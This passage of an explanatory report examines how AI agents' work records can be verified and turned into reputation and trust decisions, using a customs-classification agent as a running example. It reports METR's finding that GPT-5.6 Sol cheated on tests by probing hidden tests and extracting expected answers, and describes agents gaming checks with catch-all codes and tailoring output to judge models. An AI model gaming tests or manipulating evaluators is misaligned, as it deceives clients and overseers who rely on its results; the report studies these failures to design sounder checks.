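|---|---|---|
| The wrong code in the delivered file | The model read the database's reply and chose a code | The customs agent |
| The database's reply | A lookup at 14:05 on 3 March | The tariff database |
| The database's list of codes for ceramics | A yearly update on 4 January | An employee of the database company |
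| Last year's tariff, which the employee loaded by mistake | Publication a year earlier | The customs authority |

The customs authority's document was correct for its year, and the model copied the reply accurately. The mistake happened in the update on 4 January. The importer can now follow the links forwards from the outdated list to find every other code that depends on it, including codes in files its broker hasn't yet checked.

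The graph records what each step used, but not what would have happened otherwise. The model might have chosen the wrong code even if the reply had been right. The importer can test this by asking for a re-run with the corrected reply. If the agent then gives the right code, the outdated list caused the error. The agent may still deserve some blame if the reply included the tariff's year and the agent failed to notice it.

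### Dividing credit among agents and tools

A reputation system that counts only finished jobs would attribute the wrong code to the customs agent alone. A system that also uses the graph can record the failure against the tariff database as well, which warns other agents that use the database. It can also credit the database for successes, since much of an agent's good record may come from using an excellent database.

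Shapley values are a standard way of dividing credit for a joint result. The method adds the participants in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the result. Suppose the agent gets 60 out of 100 codes right by itself and 90 with the database, while the database can't produce anything by itself. If the agent comes first, it contributes 60 and the database contributes 30. If the database comes first, it contributes nothing and the agent contributes 90. On average, the agent gets credit for 75 codes and the database for 15.

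This requires knowing how well every combination would have done. Two participants have only four combinations, counting the empty one, but ten have 1,024.

*A two-layer model for attributing reputation across agent compositions*, a proposal on an online forum, is designed to avoid this calculation. The agent declares which tools it used for each job and must buy a stake in each one on a platform called Intuition. When the outcome is known, the tools gain or lose reputation in proportion to the agent's stakes at the time of the job, so the agent can't escape a loss by selling early.

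The stake is meant to stop an agent from naming a respected tool that it didn't use. According to the proposal, such an agent would tie up money in a tool whose results don't match its own. But if the tool is good, the stake may make a profit, so the agent could lie without losing money. A receipt signed by the tool would be better evidence that the agent called it. The proposal also says that stakes alone probably won't be enough for valuable jobs, and it suggests adding hardware attestation or zero-knowledge proofs later.

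It also leaves open how to credit the agent's own contribution, which includes its instructions, choice of tools and decisions to retry. One suggestion is to compare the agent's results with those of other agents using the same tools. If the others average 90% and the customs agent gets 80%, its own handling may explain the difference. Over 20 jobs, though, luck or harder products could explain it equally well. According to the proposal, such differences are noisy, and nobody has tested the method.

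### What signatures add to the graph

If the operator writes the whole graph itself, it can blame the database for the agent's mistakes. To prevent this, each party should sign the steps it carried out and include hashes of the data it used and produced. The database would sign its reply, and the agent would sign the code along with the hash of that reply. The agent then couldn't substitute another reply later, and the database's owner couldn't deny that the database sent this one.

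A reader has to check many signatures and links at once. *SCITT Composite Verification* (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes a program that checks a set of signed statements and the relationships between them. The program reports which statements passed, which evidence is missing or out of date, and which statements contradict each other.

Signatures can't correct a false input that everyone recorded faithfully. In the example, the database returned last year's code and the agent received it, so every signature is valid even though the answer is wrong. A signed graph also doesn't show that the agent listed every source it used. An agent could copy a code from an unreliable website and leave that step out, and the omission would go unnoticed unless other records revealed it.

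### SCITT in late 2026

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF working group developing common formats for signed statements and the logs that hold them. It started with software supply chains, where a statement might list a program's components or report a security scan. Birkholz and colleagues' architecture, which the IETF published in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track, works like this:

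1. An issuer signs a statement and names its subject, such as a particular version of a program.
2. A transparency service checks the signature and applies its own rules for admission, which it must also publish in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a signed inclusion proof. SCITT calls this proof a "receipt", but it shows only that the statement is in the log, not that any call took place.
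4. The issuer or another party attaches the proof to the statement, so readers can check it without contacting the service. A statement can carry proofs from several services.

A reader can use the subject field to collect statements by different issuers about the same agent. Services must keep a log that only grows and must not show readers conflicting versions. The standard doesn't specify how they must do this, so a reader still has to find out whether a particular service has independent witnesses or some other protection. Birkholz and colleagues say the system can't stop issuers from being dishonest and can only hold them accountable.

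The rest of the work was unfinished in late November, according to the working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. A specification of how programs communicate with a transparency service was in final editing. One log format was due for a decision by the IETF's steering group on 17 December, and another had just become a working-group draft.

The list also included 39 related documents, more than a dozen of which concerned AI agents, with titles such as *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*. All of these were individual submissions, and one was a notice that its author had abandoned a proposal for agent payments. SCITT therefore had a general standard for logging signed statements, but no agreed format for the work of AI agents.

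### Keeping a public log confidential

Importers don't want competitors to read their product lists, but a log that hides everything can't support a public reputation. Certificate Transparency reveals more than some website owners would like. Laurie and colleagues warn that outsiders can search its logs for little-known domain names, some of which suggest which software a company uses.

A log can store a salted hash of each record instead of the record. Birkholz and colleagues allow this for statements that are too large or too sensitive to send to a transparency service. The operator can't remove an entry from the log, but if a client asks it to delete personal data, it can destroy its copy of the record and the salt, and the remaining hash reveals nothing useful. However, a reader who finds only hashes can't tell successes from failures, or which entries belong to the customs agent.

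Encryption, as in Sello, lets chosen readers see the contents, but everyone else faces the same problem. With selective disclosure, as in Farley's receipt format, an operator that chooses which fields to reveal for each job can reveal only the good outcomes.

A sensible compromise is to decide in advance which fields will be public. Every entry would show the agent's key, the order number, the times and the outcome, while the client's name and the products would stay encrypted or hashed. Anyone could then count 157 orders and 119 successes without learning that one order included a ceramic knife.

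The public fields would still show how much work the agent gets and when. Birkholz and colleagues note that even a log of hashes can reveal the order of events if someone combines it with data from related systems. Publishing entries in daily batches would hide the exact times, but clients would wait longer for proof that a job is in the log.

Searches can also give information away, since a log's operator can see which agent the importer is looking up. Figuera suggests private information retrieval, which lets a reader fetch an entry without revealing which one, but it would add considerable overhead. Adding random noise to published results would also protect clients, but Chishti and colleagues point out that it makes the results weaker evidence.

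## Establishing that the recorded work was done well

The customs agent's record can be genuine and complete even when some of its tariff codes are wrong. Suppose a marketplace numbered and logged the order before the work began, and a neutral company hosts the server. Remote attestation shows that the approved program produced the file, and the tariff database signed a receipt for each of the 200 lookups. But the agent described twelve ceramic knives to the database as steel, so the database correctly returned the code for steel knives, which is the wrong code for those twelve items.

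Someone reading this record could easily mistake one of the first three facts below for the fourth.

| Fact | In this job | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The agent delivered a file within forty minutes | Whether the codes in the file are right |
| Paid | The escrow service released $20 | Whether anyone looked at the file before the deadline for objections |
| Passed the tests | Every code has the right number of digits and appears in this year's tariff | Whether each code fits its product |
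| Correct | No, only 188 of the 200 codes are right | |

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling payments between agents, gives the example of an agent that books a hotel room for the wrong date. The booking is real and the payment goes through, but the traveller has no room for the night they need.

A relying party can determine the quality of the recorded work in six ways, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive: automatic tests, repetition by a second agent, a model acting as judge, the client's acceptance, expert review and the later outcome.

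### Automatic tests

A program can check the file for missing rows, mistyped codes and codes that no longer exist using almost no compute, but it can't detect a valid code assigned to the wrong product. An agent that knows these checks can exploit them by giving every doubtful product a catch-all code such as "other articles", which always passes.

An agent can also exploit the test itself. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks in June 2026. In one task, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR counts such behaviour as cheating, along with any strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the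 same software.

METR reports a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the model's cheating.

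| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, which is METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given, as the suite can't reliably measure horizons this long |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. The middle one is especially uncertain because excluding the runs that involved cheating left no data for several informative long tasks.

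All three figures come from the same runs and differ because of a rule about what counts as success. Signing and logging every run would have shown that the runs were authentic, but it wouldn't have brought the figures closer together, because a log can't supply that rule.

A job history has the same problem. If an agent does 60 of 100 jobs properly, fails 20 and passes 20 by exploiting the test, its success rate is 60%, 75% or 80%, depending on whether the exploits count as failures, are excluded or count as successes. The marketplace should therefore publish its counting rule before the work starts and log cheating as a separate outcome, so that readers can recalculate the rate. Even then, they can only count the cheating that someone detected.

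### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also misjudge honest work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark Kaddour and colleagues used, were broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

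OpenAI found four main flaws. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular way of writing the solution. Some instructions left out requirements that nobody could reasonably have guessed, and others pointed to the wrong behaviour. These three flaws make correct work fail. The fourth flaw is tests that check too little, which lets incomplete work pass. Experienced engineers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, more than a quarter of those they considered broken.

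The tasks came from real software projects, whose developers had written each test to check one particular change, not every valid solution. Using real projects also made cheating easier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

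The audit also weakens Kaddour and colleagues' evidence that agents are overconfident. If 30 of their 100 tasks were broken and had wrongly failed a correct solution every time, the gap between estimated and actual success rates would shrink from 38 percentage points to 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and from 34 to 4 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some overconfidence remains even under this extreme assumption, but the true gap is probably smaller than the published one.

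### A second agent, and a model as judge

The importer could have another agent classify the same 200 products and send the broker only those on which the two disagree. This roughly doubles the cost of the job. It catches mistakes that only one agent makes but misses those that both make.

Suppose each agent gets 20 of the 200 codes wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 36 products and both be wrong on only about two. If they make the same mistake on ten products, they will disagree on 20, and the ten shared errors will look like confirmed answers. Agents built on the same model, or using the same outdated tariff, are likely to share errors. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for panels of checking agents, therefore records each agent's model family, the data it can read, and a weight for its past reliability. An operator that knows which model will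 do the checking can run that model first and submit its answers.

A judging model reads the finished work instead of redoing it. It can assess what a fixed test can't, such as whether the agent's reasons for a code make sense. But a plausible explanation can mislead it, as happened to the second agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment when they saw finished code. An agent can also tailor its writing to the judge by sounding certain or leaving out its doubts. Chishti and colleagues cite research in which groups of language models learned to manipulate their evaluators.

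OpenAI's audit allows a rare comparison of judging models with experts. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Models then investigated these tasks by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. The results differed most on tests that checked too little, which the model-based process identified as the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. The model-based process was therefore weakest at noticing that bad work could pass, the error that would harm the importer most.

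The engineers' and models' reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could read the models' analysis after forming their own first opinion. Neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed some broken ones.

### Clients, experts and later events

A marketplace can hold the fee until the client accepts the work or a dispute period ends. The client may notice problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a file that the broker's software can't open. But a client that hires an agent because it can't classify products itself is unlikely to spot a wrong code, and a busy client may not look at all. The record should therefore show whether the client accepted the work or let the deadline pass. An agent can exploit a short dispute period by making its work slow to check. Clients can cheat too, by disputing good work to get a refund. *RAILS* points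 out that payments between agents have no equivalent of the chargebacks that protect card users, so the marketplace has to provide its own dispute rules.

An expert such as the importer's broker can recognise a ceramic knife that the agent has coded as steel. Checking all 200 products might cost more than the $20 job, but the broker can check a random sample. If ten codes are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 66% chance of including at least one. The broker must choose the sample after delivery, as with an auditor's re-runs. Experts also disagree, which is why OpenAI used five per task and escalated disputed cases.

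A later outcome can expose mistakes that everyone missed. If customs officers reclassify the knives a year later, the importer learns that the agent was wrong. But officers inspect only some shipments, so a shipment that clears customs may still have the wrong code. An agent can't easily influence an inspection, but it can choose jobs whose shipments officers are unlikely to inspect. A fine may also arrive after the operator has changed the model or abandoned the agent's identity.

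### Recording how strong the check was

These methods differ so much that a bare entry of "success" is nearly useless. In the AgentReputation framework, by Chishti and colleagues, each item of evidence records the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check and the time, along with any later disputes, reversals and penalties. The framework ranks checks by strength. In its software example, automatic code analysis is lowest, running tests is higher, and review by an expert who tries to break the program is highest.

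The framework keeps a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Only evidence from that kind of work counts towards the card, and stronger and more recent checks count for more. An agent therefore can't use thousands of easy, lightly checked jobs to win a difficult one.

Chishti and colleagues illustrate this with a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, as judged by automatic tests, but its ten security jobs have been checked only by automatic scans. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging jobs, but experts have reviewed its 30 security audits and found 85% successful. An ordinary score would probably favour the first agent, while AgentReputation favours the second.

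This scenario is invented. Chishti and colleagues present a conceptual framework but do not report evaluating it, so nobody knows whether using it would lead to better choices of agent in practice. Even in the scenario, 30 audits leave a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, so the second agent's record is relevant but limited evidence.

Ranking the checks is also harder than the example suggests. A rank doesn't show how many automatic tests are worth one expert review, and Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to measure a check's strength. SWE-bench Pro shows that two sets of automatic tests can deserve very different ranks. A marketplace could measure strength directly by planting known mistakes in some files and recording the share each check catches. For the customs job, a useful entry would be "household goods; broker checked 20 of 200 codes, chosen at random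 after delivery; 19 correct".

### ERC-8004's validation registry

ERC-8004's third registry is meant to hold independent checks of this kind. In the draft hosted by Ethereum, the agent's owner or operator files a request that names a validator and links to the job's inputs and outputs. Only that validator can answer. It gives a score from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed) and can add a tag and a link to its evidence. It can answer again later, replacing its first verdict with one based on the outcome.

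*RAILS* observes that the registry determines where a result goes, but not how the validator must reach it. A validator's score can therefore be ambiguous. In an example from Ethereum's discussion thread, a service that judges agents' proposed actions returns 78, meaning that it is 78% confident in a verdict of "caution", but a reader could easily take the number for a good mark. The service's operator, who gave the example, suggests standard tags to show whether a validator repeated the computation, checked a hardware report or gave a judgement.

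Researchers found no track record for the registry on live blockchains. Xiong and colleagues observed no deployment on the main networks of Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base up to 13 May 2026. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as live only on test networks while its developers finished the part that handles hardware attestation. The 0G blockchain adopted the official contracts in June but received only the identity and reputation registries, according to 0G Labs' *0G Now Supports ERC-8004, the Trustless Agents Standard* (2026). Singh reported no change by September.

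Announcements do not reliably show what is running. Mantle (2026) described all three registries when it announced its deployment in February, but Quicknode's April list showed Mantle's validation registry as pending.

### Who checks and pays the validators

The operator names the validator, so it can choose a lenient one or run one itself. It can also ask several validators privately and file a request only with one that has promised a pass. According to a Quicknode guide (2026), a validator that never responds leaves the request open with no score, and nobody can score an agent without a request. A reader who looks only at the average score will miss the unanswered requests. The importer would be safer if it chose the validator or had the marketplace assign one at random, as Chishti and colleagues recommend for important jobs.

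*ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would replace the single validator with a network. A client could request five validators from at least three operators, set a deadline, and get a price in advance. If the operators really are separate, an attacker would have to corrupt three of the five validators to win a majority vote. But the party that collects the answers can leave some out, and the draft's first version gives readers no way to detect this. Participants in its discussion suggest selecting validators by a public formula, so that anyone can see whose answer is missing, or having each validator publish its answer separately.

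A validator that posts a deposit can lose it for giving a false verdict. If the customs agent would pay up to $20 for a false pass, and somebody rechecks one verdict in ten, the deposit must exceed $200 for accepting the bribe to lose the validator money on average, ignoring lost future business. The recheck must also be able to prove the verdict wrong.

Others can check a validator's result when the validator only repeats a computation. AgentChain, a project described in Ethereum's thread, lets anyone challenge a result by putting up a deposit. The two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement to a smaller part of the computation, and eleven rounds are enough to find one disputed step among four billion. A proof of that step decides the case, and the winner collects both deposits and the fee held in escrow. As with any re-run, challenges would not catch a mistake that is faithfully repeated.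 Challengers also earn nothing while validators are honest, so they may stop checking.

The operator of the judging service points out that a judgement can't be proved wrong in this way. It proposes that validators that issue judgements publish each verdict before the outcome is known and keep a public record of both. That record is a calibration history for the validator, which a reader can score like any other forecaster's. The operator already sells judgements on these terms, so it has an interest in the idea, but the reasoning is sound. However, customs outcomes are so slow and patchy that a validator might need years to build a useful record.

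Someone also has to pay for all this, and an operator that pays has reason to prefer validators that pass its work. The importer has the best reason to want accuracy, but may not spend $30 to check a $20 job. *RAILS* expects sellers to pay, as shops already pay for fraud prevention. The comparison is weaker for transactions between agents, because shops pay partly to avoid chargebacks, and *RAILS* notes that agents have none.

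Even respected evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

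## Turning evidence into a decision about how much to entrust

Suppose the importer finds a customs agent whose record passes these checks. Of the agent's 127 sessions, 119 succeeded. A marketplace numbered and logged each session before it began, so the operator had little chance to leave out failures. The importer still has to decide whether to give this agent the next job, how much money to let it handle, and what precautions to take.

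### From 119 successes to a range of success rates

The observed success rate is 93.7%, but an agent with a true rate of 91% or 96% could easily have produced the same record. The importer needs to know which true rates are plausible.

A standard method starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. It then weights each rate p by the chance of getting this particular series of 119 successes and 8 failures at that rate, which is p<sup>119</sup>(1 − p)<sup>8</sup>. The series is about 100 times as likely at a rate of 94% as at a rate of 85%.

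Scaling these weights to add up to one gives a curve called a Beta distribution. After s successes and f failures, its parameters are s + 1 and f + 1, which here are 120 and 9. Its mean is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), or 120/129, which is 93%. Only 5% of the distribution lies below about 89%, so the importer can be 95% confident that the true rate is higher.

The choice of prior matters little with this much evidence. If the importer thought most agents in this market were good, it might start as if it had already seen eight extra successes, which would raise its estimate from 93.0% to 93.4%. For an agent with no record, though, the same change would raise the estimate from 50% to 90%.

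A record with no failures still leaves some uncertainty about an agent's failure rate. If an agent fails in a fraction x of sessions, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − x)<sup>n</sup>. This drops to 5% when x is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 200 clean sessions, the true failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5%.

### How large a loss the record can justify

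At the earlier prices of $50 for the broker and $20 for the agent, hiring the agent saves $30. This is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure multiplied by the loss is less than $30. With an estimated failure rate of 7%, the importer can accept a potential loss of up to about $430. At the cautious end of the range, a failure rate of 11%, the limit is about $270.

For a single job, the importer should use the average estimate. The cautious estimate is more useful if the importer plans to send fifty jobs before it sees any results, because a misjudgement would then affect all fifty.

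The limit depends on the client as well as the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that a client sets for a particular task. A toy importer that would lose $100 from a wrong file needs a success rate above 70%, while a chemical importer that would lose $3,000 needs 99%. Based on the same record, the toy importer should hire this agent and the chemical importer shouldn't.

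### Counting the sessions that resemble the job

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They describe one remedy, which is to replace the single score with signed credentials, each for a specific kind of work. The importer can similarly sort the 127 sessions by kind of work before counting them.

Suppose the next job is to classify a file of kitchenware. Many of the agent's past sessions were for machinery parts, which have precise descriptions and are easier to classify. Some were run by an earlier version of the agent using last year's tariff. In others, the only check was an automatic test. The importer gives each group a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its counts of successes and failures by that weight.

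| Sessions | Successes | Failures | Weight | Weighted successes | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household goods, current version, checked by a broker | 26 | 4 | 1 | 26 | 4 |
| Household goods, current version, automatic tests only | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Household goods, earlier version, checked by a broker | 18 | 2 | 0.5 | 9 | 1 |
| Machinery parts | 55 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 8 | | 39 | 5 |

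The Beta distribution now has parameters 40 and 6. The estimated success rate falls from 93% to 87%, and the lower bound from 89% to about 78%. The largest acceptable loss falls from $430 to $230.

The weights are judgements, so the importer should check how much they affect the result. If it counted every household session in full, the estimate would be 90% and the limit about $310. If it ignored the earlier version, the estimate would be 86% and the limit about $215. For a potential loss of $100, the decision is the same with any of these weights. For a potential loss of $250, the importer would do better to pay its broker to check a few more recent files than to refine the weights.

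### The Agent Trust and Execution Passport

Most buyers won't do this calculation for every $20 job, so they may prefer a marketplace to summarise the evidence. *ATEP* (Stone, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from September, proposes a complete scheme for doing so, called the Agent Trust and Execution Passport. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which the draft gives as an example of a marketplace that issues passports.

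The marketplace computes the passport from append-only logs of the agent's sessions, costs, actions and visited websites, along with records of its keys, badges and reviews. The success rate is the number of completed sessions divided by all sessions ever started, so an abandoned job lowers it. The marketplace recalculates the passport after every session and signs it with a key that anyone can check against the marketplace's website.

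The agent can then take the passport to a second marketplace, which verifies the signature, checks that the passport is recent, and can accept the statistics while assigning its own level of trust. One of Stone's sample passports shows 127 sessions and a success rate of 0.94, which matches the importer's candidate.

The passport also assigns the agent to one of four tiers. The last column below shows how high the agent's failure rate could still be if it had completed the minimum number of sessions without failure.

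| Tier | Minimum sessions | Other requirement | What a browser agent may newly do | Suggested escrow | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 0 | None | Read pages | Full | Any |
| Basic | 10 | None | Click and type | Full | 26% |
| Verified | 50 | A signing key | Log in to accounts | 80% | 6% |
| Trusted | 200 | Manual review by the marketplace | Make payments | 50%, with verification optional | 1.5% |

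Stone's formula for promotion uses the number of sessions, the key and the manual review, but not the success rate. An agent that failed all of its first 50 sessions could reach the Verified tier, log in to clients' accounts and get more favourable escrow terms. The importer's candidate, with 119 successes, would be in the same tier.

A tier also never falls automatically, even if later sessions fail. Stone says this prevents "gaming via selective session deletion". If an agent could lose its tier because of failed sessions, its operator would have a motive to get them deleted. But the draft already forbids anyone to delete sessions, so this rule adds little protection, and it means the tier doesn't reflect any later failures.

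Administrators can demote an agent by hand if they log the demotion, and a person has to approve promotion to the top tier. Marketplaces may set different thresholds if they publish them. A marketplace that receives a passport should treat the passport's statistics as advisory and may require a probation period, such as five sessions in that marketplace.

Separate badges do reward success, and they expire after 90 days unless the agent still qualifies. An agent needs at least 20 sessions for the 90% badge, 50 for the 95% badge and 100 for the 99% badge. The importer's candidate would qualify only for the 90% badge. These minimums are low, since an agent with 18 successes in 20 sessions would also get the 90% badge, although the lower bound on its success rate is only about 73%.

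The passport has no field for the agent's model, so a reader can't see when an upgrade made the old sessions less relevant. A session that uses Stone's related escrow protocol counts as a success if the marketplace releases the payment, which doesn't show that the work was right. An operator could inflate the figures by hiring its own agent 50 times, although Stone claims that nobody can inflate them by hand. The public version of the passport leaves out the marketplace's signature and the agent's key, so a buyer who sees only that version has to trust the website displaying it.

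The importer could still use the full passport as a signed source of session counts, but it should make its own estimate from those counts and ignore the tier.

### Trust that fades without fresh evidence

Under the passport rules, an agent could stop working for a year and return in the same tier. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, proposes that an agent should have to keep demonstrating its reliability.

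Sato's system gives an agent five scores between 0 and 1. They measure whether its confidence is justified, whether it asks for human help at the right moments, whether it reaches its goals, how rarely it has to undo its own actions, and whether it adapts after a refusal. A supervising program calculates the scores from its own signed log. The recommended starting value is 0.5, and without new evidence each score drifts back towards it. By default, the gap halves every 30 to 60 days, depending on the score.

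An agent's score of 0.94 for reaching its goals would drop to 0.72 after 30 idle days and to 0.61 after 60, which is a heavy penalty for inactivity. If the importer instead counted each of the candidate's 127 sessions at a quarter of its weight after 60 days, the estimate would fall only from 93% to 91%, and the lower bound from 89% to about 82%. This seems more reasonable, because a pause makes the importer less certain about the agent but isn't itself a failure.

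Fading also helps bad agents. One with a score of 0.2 would rise to 0.35 after 30 idle days, so its operator could wait for the record to improve. Sato's rules are inconsistent on this point, since one prohibits any rise in an idle agent's score and another makes a score below the starting value drift up to that value.

When a score fades below a set threshold, the system recommends a review but doesn't automatically reduce what the agent may do. Operators can make some reductions automatic after strongly negative behaviour, but a person must approve every increase in authority. The system marks scores based on fewer than 20 sessions as low-confidence and can't use them to recommend a change.

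The confidence score has a different flaw. It compares the agent's stated confidence with whether the supervising program permitted the action, not with whether the action turned out well. An agent could therefore score highly for being confident in an action that the program permitted, even if the action turned out badly.

### When it pays to spend a good record

All of these estimates treat failures as accidents, but an operator can also fail on purpose. Suppose the importer asks the customs agent to pay the import duties too and gives it access to $400. The operator could take the money and disappear, even if the agent has an excellent record.

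The operator would then lose its future earnings. Suppose honest work earns it a profit of v per job, and it values a dollar from the next job at δ dollars today. The discount factor δ is below 1 because the money comes later and the next job might never come. The operator's future honest work is worth:

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

If v is $2 and δ is 0.95, this comes to $38. The operator would lose by stealing the $20 fee but gain by stealing $400. An operator that plans to close next month has a δ near zero, so even a long, perfect record gives the importer almost no protection.

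The $38 limit assumes that the theft ends all of the operator's future earnings. If the operator has only a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $19. The limit also falls if the operator can get a new identity at little cost. If it could register again for free, miss the income from ten jobs, and then earn $2 per job as before, it would lose only 38 × (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>), or about $15. If buyers treated newcomers exactly like established agents, it would lose nothing.

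The importer therefore has two limits for this agent. The record justifies risking up to $230 on an honest mistake but only about $38 on the operator's honesty. More successful sessions would raise the first limit, but would raise the second only if they also brought the operator more profitable work to lose.

### Why a better reputation can increase the temptation

More work also gives an agent more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation consists of a score and the amount of evidence supporting it. A better score, or more evidence for it, brings in more business. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee, choosing how much effort to put into quality, or steals part of the money clients have entrusted to it.

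The simplest case is one in which reputation changes slowly. Let f be the fee on each dollar of business, θ the share of each dollar that the agent could steal, and β its discount factor. Each dollar of business per period is worth f/(1 − β) to an agent that stays honest. If θ exceeds f/(1 − β), the temptation to steal grows as the agent's reputation improves.

In most of their calculations, Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 6% and a stealable share of 70%, so an agent can steal $0.70 of each dollar of business. With β = 0.95, that dollar is worth $1.20 to an honest agent, so a better reputation makes theft less attractive. With β = 0.9, it is worth only $0.60, so a better reputation makes theft more attractive. For the customs agent, the same formula gives $40 instead of $38, because in their model a thief also gives up the current fee.

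Whether theft is profitable also depends on whether the agent keeps its name afterward. In the model, an agent that keeps its name gets a bad mark but retains the rest of its history, while one that must restart under a new name loses all of it. Theft was generally profitable in fewer situations when the agent was forced to restart. But an operator who could choose would take whichever option was worth more, so making restarts easy can't make theft less attractive. The passport's permanent tiers resemble the case in which the agent keeps its history, because an agent can cheat and remain in its tier until an administrator acts.

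A deposit that the agent forfeits for stealing makes theft less profitable. If β is 0.9 and tying up money costs the agent 3% of the deposit per period, then by the model's formula a deposit of 20% of the agent's business is enough to stop temptation growing with reputation, but one of 10% isn't. Even when nobody steals, deposits make each dollar of future business less profitable, so an honest agent puts less effort into improving its reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

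These results come from theory and simulation, not market data, and the model assumes that reputation responds predictably to the quality of the work. The warning is still relevant to the passport because its top tier lets an agent make payments and also halves the escrow, so the agent can take more while there is less protection against the loss.

### Capping the loss with AgentValve

Another approach is to limit how much dishonest agents can take in total. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a payment system in which agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. A payment goes through only if a chain of agents connects the buyer to the seller and every link has enough unused trust to cover the amount. The system reserves that trust until the buyer gives feedback.

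Suppose one attacker runs a group of agents, and honest agents have extended only two links into it, worth $10 each. Every payment from an honest buyer to the group has to use one of these links, so honest buyers can have at most $20 at risk there. The limit stays at $20 even if the attacker creates a thousand more agents and has them trust one another with millions.

A new seller first pays a non-refundable fee for a link of the same value from an agent that the system's founders chose to trust. A seller that pays $20 for a $20 link and then steals $20 gains nothing. After each payment, positive feedback frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the amount paid. Neutral feedback only frees the reserved trust, and negative feedback destroys it.

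Trust can therefore grow quickly. After an honest $20 job with positive feedback, the seller has the original $20 link and a new one from the buyer, so it can receive $40. If the same buyer uses all of the available trust each time, the next jobs can be worth $80, $160 and $320. A seller could complete the first four honestly and then keep the $320 without doing the work. This loss is still within the cap, because the seller's earlier honest work raised it. The importer can avoid this by keeping its payments small, or by giving neutral feedback once it has extended as much trust as it wants.

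Dishonest buyers can also attack the system by giving good sellers negative feedback, which destroys trust between honest agents. They can do this only after paying honest sellers, and the damage is limited to a fixed multiple of what they have paid. For example, if chains can have at most four links, each dollar paid can destroy at most $3 of this trust.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype of AgentValve on a local blockchain, using a network built from real Ethereum transactions and artificial payments. The amount at risk stayed within the cap with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving an ordinary payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is affordable for a $20 job. The test doesn't show how much trust real buyers would extend, or whether honest newcomers would get enough to find work.

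The cap also covers only the payments. The seller gets the money immediately, and leaving negative feedback doesn't get it back. If a wrong customs code leads to a $2,000 fine, the system doesn't account for that loss.

### A route in for newcomers

If every importer demanded 127 past sessions, no new agent could get its first job. A new agent can start with jobs where a failure would lose little money. Under the uniform prior, an agent with n successes and no failures has an estimated failure rate of 1/(n + 2). With the $30 saving from the customs example, the importer can risk a loss of up to $30 × (n + 2). That is $60 for the first job and $360 after ten successes, provided the later jobs are similar to the earlier ones.

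Supervised trials provide evidence sooner. The importer can run them on files that its broker has already coded, as in the retest of a new model version, so a mistake does no harm. But after five clean sessions, the probation period in Stone's example, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. After 20, when Sato's low-confidence warning disappears, it could still be as high as 14%. After 30, the number used in the retest, the limit falls to about 10%.

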